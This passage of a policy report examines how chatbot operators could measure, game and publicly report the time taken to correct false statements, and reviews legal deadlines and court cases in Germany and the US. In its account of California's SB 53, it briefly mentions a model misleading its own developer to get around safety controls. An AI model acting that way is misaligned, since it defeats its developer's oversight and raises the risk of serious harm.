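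*On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* notes that researchers can't apply the Kaplan–Meier method directly to such ranges. They either choose a date within each range, as above, or use Turnbull's method, which estimates the curve from the ranges themselves. Midpoints are convenient, but *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* warns that they can bias the results when checks are far apart, especially early on. The midpoint for Munich would be day 44, but there is no evidence for that date. Publishing the range is more honest, and daily checks in the first weeks would make it narrow.

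### Counting wrong answers as well as days

Two falsehoods that take equally long to correct can reach very different numbers of people. A rough measure of exposure is the number of relevant questions per day times the error rate times the number of days, calculated for each period and then added up.

For example, users might ask 20,000 questions a day on a popular subject about which a model repeats a falsehood. For two days after the operator is notified, the falsehood appears in 40% of answers. The operator then adds a prompt line that cuts the rate to 5%, and 28 days later a better correction cuts it to 0.5%.

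| Days after notification | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 40% | 16,000 |
| 3–30 | 5% | 28,000 |
| 31–60 | 0.5% | 3,000 |

The operator might announce that it fixed the error in two days, but 31,000 of the 47,000 wrong answers, or 66%, come after the fix. Adding the prompt line a day earlier would have prevented 7,000 wrong answers, and lowering the error rate to 2% instead of 5% for those 28 days would have prevented 16,800.

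The count also leaves out wrong answers given before notification. At the same rate, the chatbot would have given 240,000 in the 30 days before notification, five times as many as in the 60 days afterwards. Social media companies' reports have the same gap. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that these companies typically publish the time from a notice to their action, which doesn't show how long a post was online. The researchers instead measured the time from publication to removal on five platforms, then simulated how illegal posts spread. In the simulations, removal within hours greatly reduced exposure, while removal after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference.

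A late correction is often more useful for a chatbot than for a social media post. Most people see a post soon after it appears, but people may ask a chatbot about a medicine or a company at a steady rate for years. Breaking news is closer to the social media case because the questions fall off quickly. If 20,000 people ask on the first day and the number halves every day, there will be about 40,000 questions in all, and a correction after two days comes too late for 30,000 of them.

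Exposure is only an estimate of harm, because one person may ask five times and another may post the answer where thousands read it. The error rate is uncertain too. If the true rate were 1%, which a test of 300 answers can miss, the model in this example would give 200 wrong answers a day.

### What counts as corrected, and for which errors

Time to correction depends on how low the error rate must fall before a falsehood counts as corrected. In the example above, it is 2 days if the threshold is 10% and 30 days if it is 1%. If the threshold is 0.1%, the falsehood is still uncorrected after 60 days. A published correction time therefore tells the public very little unless the operator also publishes its threshold.

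The threshold should be stricter for more harmful errors. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for a film's release date but not for an invented fraud conviction. Verifying a stricter threshold takes far more test answers. The correction should also last. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as removed only if it stayed out, though they allowed it to reappear for up to three revisions of the page. They also required the correction to be visible in the article itself, not just as a warning in the reference list. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to require that users get the right fact, if there is one.

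Separating errors by severity prevents quick corrections of minor errors from hiding slow corrections of serious ones. If an operator corrects 90 minor errors in one day each and 10 serious ones in 40 days each, its overall median is one day. Real groups can differ by even more days. On Wikipedia, the median was 228 days for citations in the physical sciences but 2,720 days in the life sciences.

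Too many classes leave too few cases in each. If an operator has 30 errors a quarter, three classes would hold about ten each, but ten classes would hold only about three each. It is probably best to use a few classes based on possible harm and to report exposure separately.

### Errors that come back

A quick correction is less useful if the falsehood returns in the next model. Gaikwad counts an error as a recurrence if the operator has already closed an earlier error of the same class, and defines the recurrence rate as the share of a period's incidents that are recurrences.

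This rate depends heavily on how broad the classes are. If "confuses two companies" is one class, the first mix-up between Marsh Lane Freight and Marsh Lane Foods counts as a recurrence of any earlier mix-up between other firms. If the class is "attributes Marsh Lane Foods' fine to Marsh Lane Freight", recurrences will be rare. Gaikwad therefore requires operators to publish the classification with the rate, and forbids comparing rates based on different classifications. The rate may also fall only because the operator is noticing fewer errors.

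For known falsehoods, it would be more useful to measure the time from each falsehood's correction until it returns. Clark and colleagues describe the same measure in cancer research, the time from a patient's response to treatment until relapse. The Kaplan–Meier method works for this measure too, with falsehoods that haven't returned by the latest test treated as censored cases. A complainant could then learn, for example, that an estimated 8% of corrected errors returned within 90 days, which they couldn't learn from Gaikwad's rate.

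Operators also need a rule for when a returning error restarts the clock. Under Gaikwad's draft, if staff remove a mitigation too early and the falsehood comes back, the original incident continues. But an operator that closes cases quickly could call the return a new incident. If someone had reported the falsehood about Starbuck again on day 121, and Meta had closed the new complaint in 10 days, Meta could have recorded two corrections, of 18 and 10 days, while Starbuck would have counted one of 131 days. Keeping the original start date would be fairer if the same falsehood returns in answers to the same test questions within a fixed period, such as 90 days.

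### How operators could game the measure

Self-reported times can be implausibly short. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that over the first 100 days, X's records always showed it acting on the day a user posted the content. TikTok, with the next shortest delays, did so in 89% of its decisions. Truong and colleagues later left X out of their study because of suspicious patterns in its data.

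Starting a new record can also make an operator look fast. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that the mean delay between posting and moderation was 457.9 days for content posted before the database opened, but 3.9 days for content posted afterwards. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the platforms became faster. Older content appeared in the database only if it was still unmoderated when the database opened, while the delay for newer content could not exceed the time since the opening. A chatbot operator that counts only complaints received and resolved this quarter would look fast for the same reason, even if its data were accurate.

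Other methods exploit the definitions in this section.

| What the operator does | Effect on its figures | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the clock when a complaint is "complete" | Removes the early delay | The date of first contact, through any channel |
| Rejects difficult complaints as disputed | Removes slow cases | The share of complaints it confirms, with reasons |
| Finds and corrects many trivial errors itself | Lowers the median | Separate figures for outside complaints |
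| Moves a slow case to a lower severity class | Improves the serious class | The original class and every later change |
| Blocks all answers on the subject | Error rate falls to zero | The share of answers that give the right fact |
| Tests only the reported wording | Recovery comes sooner | Tests with questions the operator hasn't seen |
| Counts only near-identical questions as relevant | Lowers exposure | The rule for selecting questions from the logs |

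An operator can make its correction times look much shorter by padding the record with trivial errors. Adding 30 errors that were corrected within a day to the ten in the survival example lowers the median from 9 days to 1, and the share still open after day 30 from 25% to about 6%. Readers could detect this under Gaikwad's rule that operators state how they learned of each error, provided the operator publishes separate figures for each source.

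An honest operator can also do harm by pursuing a short correction time. Staff under pressure to correct every error within a day will tend to choose blunt filters and skip the control questions. Truong and colleagues note a similar risk on social media, where faster removal can lead platforms to take down more legal posts by mistake. Reports of correction time therefore need to include the change in the error rate on the control questions.

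## Legal deadlines and public reporting

Laws rarely give a chatbot's operator a fixed number of days to correct a false statement. Most existing deadlines are for replying to a person's request or reporting a serious incident to a regulator. Courts can order an operator to stop making a false claim, but only after someone sues.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Does it apply to ordinary false statements? |
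|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | A request from the person concerned | One month to reply, or three for complex requests | Yes, if they are about a living person |
| China's draft of April 2023 | The operator finds prohibited output, or a user reports it | Three months to prevent repetition | Yes, but it never took effect |
| China's final measures | The operator discovers illegal content | "Promptly" | Only if they are illegal |
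| EU AI Act | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days to report, less for the gravest cases | Rarely |
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days to report | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours to report | No |

### The GDPR's one month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about identifiable living people. Article 5 requires organisations to keep such information accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have errors about themselves corrected "without undue delay". Under Article 12, the organisation has one month to tell the person what it has done, or to explain why it refuses and where to complain. It can take two more months for complex requests if it explains the delay within the first month.

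So the one-month deadline applies only to the reply. An operator that refuses on day 29, with reasons, has met it even if the chatbot still makes the false claim. If Tom Osei complained about an invented fraud conviction on 1 December, he could expect an answer around the start of January, or around the start of March if the operator extended the deadline. Article 18 lets him ask the operator to restrict its use of the disputed information while it checks the facts, which for a chatbot would probably mean a temporary filter.

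Marsh Lane Freight has no such right, because the GDPR doesn't protect companies. But the outdated claim "Ann Reeve runs Marsh Lane Freight" is a false statement about Reeve, so she may have a clearer right to a correction than Osei does.

Two complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, raise the question of what counts as a correction. The first, filed in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also filtering out other information about the person. Austria's data protection authority passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still working on it in March 2025. That month noyb filed the second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children.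 ChatGPT had since begun to search the web and no longer made this claim, but noyb argued that the false information could remain in the model. It is unclear whether regulators have decided either case.

If the law is interpreted to cover only a model's answers, an operator could comply by adding a filter or a search. If the information in the weights also has to be accurate, the operator would have to retrain or edit the model, which would probably take months.

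### China's three months

China's internet regulator came closest to setting a real deadline for correction in its April 2023 draft rules for generative AI, which required content to be true and accurate. When an operator found output that broke the rules, or a user reported it, the operator had to filter it and then had three months to stop the model from generating it again, for example by further training. An operator on the 60-day release schedule described earlier would only just have complied, because a correction on that schedule can wait up to 90 days.

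The final measures took effect in August 2023 without the three-month deadline. Operators must act "promptly", and only on illegal content, but they must still correct the model through training and report the matter to the authorities. The duty to be accurate became a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Operators must also publish how they handle complaints and how long a response takes. Each operator can choose its own time limit, but complainants can at least hold it to that limit.

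### Incident reports

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take corrective action immediately if a system breaks the Act's rules. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but not normally chatbots that answer general questions. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit assessment.

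Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident means death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that inventing a murder conviction is such a breach, but naming the wrong company director almost certainly isn't. For someone like Osei, the Act mainly adds a right to complain to a regulator. LG München I pointed this out in the case about Google's AI Overviews and said other legal remedies remain available.

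California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a deadline for correcting false statements or requires a report when a chatbot gives a user a false fact. California's list of incidents includes death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only deception on the list is a model misleading its own developer to get around safety controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

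### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

The Munich publishers could not use the GDPR because they are companies, so LG München I applied the general civil law that protects a business's reputation. That law distinguishes someone who makes a damaging statement from someone who only helps others find it. Under a 2018 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine that lists links belongs to the second group and has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to AI Overviews.

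The court disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. They summarised the results in new words and headings, and they opened with "Yes" in answer to the search. More important to the court, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result. The publishers also had nobody else to sue, since the linked sites had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, no one would be responsible for a falsehood that takes some checking to disprove.

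Google replied that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court cited a press-law rule that a publisher is liable for a front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if further reading would disprove it. PPC Land highlights the court's remark that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if readers had to check every link. The court also rejected the comparison with ordinary search, because people need search to find anything online but can manage without an overview.

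The court did not decide whether Google has to check overviews before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Once they had, Google should have compared the overview with its sources, but the court did not say how many days that should take.

The court's approach to proof would help people who are the subject of invented claims. Google had to show that most of the seriously damaging statements of fact were true, and negative customer reviews were not enough. The publishers had to disprove only the milder claim that they worked with a debt collector, and they lost on that point. Under this approach, Osei wouldn't have to prove that no court had ever convicted him of fraud.

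Google also argued that it had done its duty, that there was no danger of repetition and that the case was no longer urgent, because the text no longer appeared. The court accepted that the overviews had changed, at least for the time being. But Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and even by its own account, nobody could be sure that the algorithms would not produce them again. An undertaking would only make a recurrence more expensive for Google, without lowering the error rate.

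The court set a maximum fine of €250,000 for each future breach, with detention of Google's managers as an alternative. It imposed no fine for the original overviews. The order doesn't specify a tolerated error rate, which is hard to reconcile with how these systems work. If 5,000 people a month ran the search and the error rate were 0.1%, the false claim would still appear about five times a month. German courts fine a company for breaking such an order only if the company is at fault, so frequent testing and a quick response should help Google's case.

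The ruling was not yet final in June. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. The status of the appeal is unclear.

### Other German courts

A court in Aachen has since followed the Munich court. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a doctor learned on 28 August 2026 that Google's AI Mode had attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that belonged to another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, and Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not help either. The court prohibited the statements on 24 September, 27 days after his first message and within the time the GDPR allows for a reply.

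The doctor's sworn statement was sufficient evidence in these urgent proceedings, and the judges already knew that the criminal case concerned someone else. They also wrote that Google would have discovered the error if it had asked its own AI about his objections. This may work for a simple mix-up between two professors, but it is a poor general method because models can have trouble recognising a correct answer.

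A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges saw AI summaries as a digest of other people's websites, not as Google's own commercial statements. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this approach and warns that broad liability could lead operators to block too much. But the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling, which concerned reputation. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false, PPC Land reports.

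### Walters and Starbuck

American courts have so far favoured operators more, but the case OpenAI won did not involve an ignored complaint. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) describes how a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it.

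In May 2025 the court rejected Walters's claim for several separate reasons. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes them at length. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful operator would have done differently, and the judge held that knowing a model can make mistakes isn't negligence. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

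The law professor who wrote the blog thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about future ones. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company of its size largely sets that practice. If operators published their correction times, a court would have a more independent basis for comparison.

Starbuck's case against Google is different because he complained repeatedly. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge's opinion of 24 July, gives dates that earlier news reports lacked. The opinion takes them from his complaint, whose allegations the judge had to accept as true at this stage:

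- On 13 December 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading false statements about him, and tagged the company. A Google employee contacted him that day.
- In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.
- On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck wrote to Google, and its legal department received both letters.
- Between 14 August and 17 October 2025, Google's AI tools produced the 22 outputs he is suing over. Four of them placed him at the Capitol riot.

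The last of these outputs came 78 days after the first letter. That interval isn't a correction time, because the court hasn't seen the letters and nobody has established which falsehoods they listed.

As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google argued that its warnings to users ruled this out, as in *Walters*. Adams replied that the Georgia court had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Walters had not shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck says he told Google beforehand. If his letters identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted but did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

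The ruling does not indicate who will win, because a claim in Delaware survives at this stage if success is merely possible. The judge accepted as possible a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, although models' statements about their own behavior are unreliable. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI answer can be defamatory.

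A private person like Osei would usually have to prove only negligence. In either country, a clear and dated complaint would strengthen his case. In Munich, such a complaint triggered the duty to check, and in Delaware it could help show what Google knew. Operators therefore have good reason to record when each complaint arrived, though they may be reluctant to publish those dates.

### What operators publish now

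No major operator appears to publish a list of known falsehoods with the dates it heard of each one and corrected it. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts, and OpenAI publishes release notes. Both have also written detailed accounts of a few serious faults, but these were mostly faults in behaviour and quality.

When people in Europe ask Google to remove search links about them under privacy law, it counts the requests and publishes the share of links it removes, along with anonymised examples of its decisions. Google could report complaints about AI answers in the same format.

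### A sample entry

A useful public record would have an entry for each confirmed falsehood. The example below shows how the entry for an invented case, Marsh Lane Freight, might have looked at the end of 2026.

| Field | Entry on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim class | Outdated fact: who runs a small company. Low severity |
| Notification | 1 December, from a person concerned, through the feedback form |
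| Confirmation | 2 December |
| Cause | Old name in the weights and in one website. The system also skipped some searches |
| Mitigation | Line in the system prompt from 3 December, still in place |
| Tested recovery | 5 December, four days after notification |
| Products corrected | Website and apps, current model |
| Still wrong | API with search off (95% of answers), and older snapshots until they retire on 5 March 2027 |
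| Test | 300 different wordings, one answer each, by someone who did not write the correction |
| Error rate | 59% before, 0.7% after (2 of 300, 95% interval 0.2 to 2.4%) |
| Threshold | Upper end of the interval below 3% |
| Right fact given | 98% of answers |
| Control questions | 20 of 200 wrong before, 21 after |
| Reversion | Not yet |
| Recurrences | None by the last retest, on 28 December |

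Because there is a row for products that are still wrong, the operator can't present four days as the full correction time. A broker that uses the API would learn from that row that its customers may still read the old name. The entry doesn't name the firm or its directors, but Osei would receive the case number and could check whether the operator had described his complaint fairly.

Single entries don't show which complaints the operator left out, so the operator would also need to publish totals. Suppose it received 400 complaints in a quarter, confirmed 220, rejected 130 and had not yet decided on 50. It had corrected 170 of the confirmed errors, and the other 50 were still uncorrected, 12 of them after more than 90 days. Readers could compare quarters to see whether the rejected share was growing, and an auditor could reread a random sample of the 130 rejected complaints. The operator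 should calculate its typical correction time from all 220 confirmed errors, using a method that accounts for those still uncorrected.

### Precedents in other fields

Security researchers have long used publication to make companies fix software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. It allows seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Since July 2025, it has also announced the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw to the company, without describing the flaw.

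The main reason for secrecy, that details would help attackers, is much weaker for false statements. Learning that a chatbot names the wrong director does not help anyone break into a system, and users would benefit from a warning. An operator could therefore publish outlines of most open cases as soon as it has confirmed them.

Two limits, as in China's draft, would suit chatbots better than a single 90-day limit, because a filter can take hours and a new model can take months. For serious falsehoods about people, for example, an operator could promise a mitigation within seven days and a tested correction that makes the mitigation unnecessary within six months.

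The code that most British newspapers follow requires them to correct significant inaccuracies "promptly and with due prominence". In California, if a newspaper publishes a correction within three weeks of receiving a written demand, the claimant can generally recover only specific financial losses. A similar rule for chatbots would reward quick corrections without punishing every error, but it would have to require tests showing that the error rate had fallen, because one corrected answer to the complainant wouldn't be enough.

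A printed correction also has a chance of reaching people who read the original article. Someone who asked a chatbot about Marsh Lane Freight in November may never ask again, and so may never see the corrected answer. The operator could, in principle, find the affected conversations and add a note to them, which no newspaper can do for its readers. Finding them would mean searching private chats, so users should have to agree first.

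Longpre and colleagues have argued for a central body that would pass each report of an AI flaw to every developer it affects. The old trade directory could cause errors in several chatbots, and at present Osei would have to complain to each operator separately. A shared report would give all the operators the same notification date, which would make their correction times easier to compare.

### Arguments for and against publication

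A public record would include the quick corrections that tend not to appear in lawsuits and news reports. Complainants could use it to check whether a month's wait is normal, and it would give customers a reason to prefer an operator that corrects errors quickly.

Critics could reply that the figures would not be comparable between operators, since one that searches hard for errors could look worse than one that doesn't. This is a good reason not to rank companies by their own records, but a weaker reason not to publish those records, because readers can still follow one operator over time if its rules stay the same.

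Operators could also manipulate the record by adding trivial errors or rejecting difficult complaints. The totals and the auditor's sample would reveal some of this, but not complaints that never entered the system, so outsiders would still need to submit test complaints and check whether they appear in the record.

Leaving out names does not always protect privacy. An entry about "a haulage firm whose founder retired in November" could still identify Marsh Lane Freight to anyone in the trade. Broader descriptions help, and for serious allegations against private people the operator could publish only totals. Google's anonymised examples suggest that this can work in many cases, but they also show that outsiders can verify little without the details.

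A record could spread the falsehoods it lists. People may remember the allegation and forget the correction, and a chatbot that finds the entry in a search could repeat the allegation. The sample entry avoids this by giving the type of claim instead of the claim itself. The exact test questions can stay in a private file for the auditor.

Political pressure is a more serious worry. Officials could attack a published list of what an operator considers false, and the operator might drop an accurate answer to avoid a dispute. The refusals on America.gov show how quickly accurate answers can disappear, whatever caused them there. Without a public record, officials could still apply the same pressure in private. Publication can't remove that pressure, but it can make the results easier to see if the operator keeps old versions of each entry, discloses government requests and reports how often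 the chatbot gives the right fact.

Company lawyers will probably object most to publishing the notification date, because it could help someone like Starbuck prove that the company knew about the error. Often the complainant can prove this anyway with a copy of the letter. The record would mainly hurt operators that left errors uncorrected, and could help those that acted within days. Still, an operator that publishes alone takes a legal risk that its competitors avoid. A law that limited damages after a prompt, tested correction, as California's does for newspapers, would reduce that risk. Requiring all large operators to publish would remove the advantage of staying silent.
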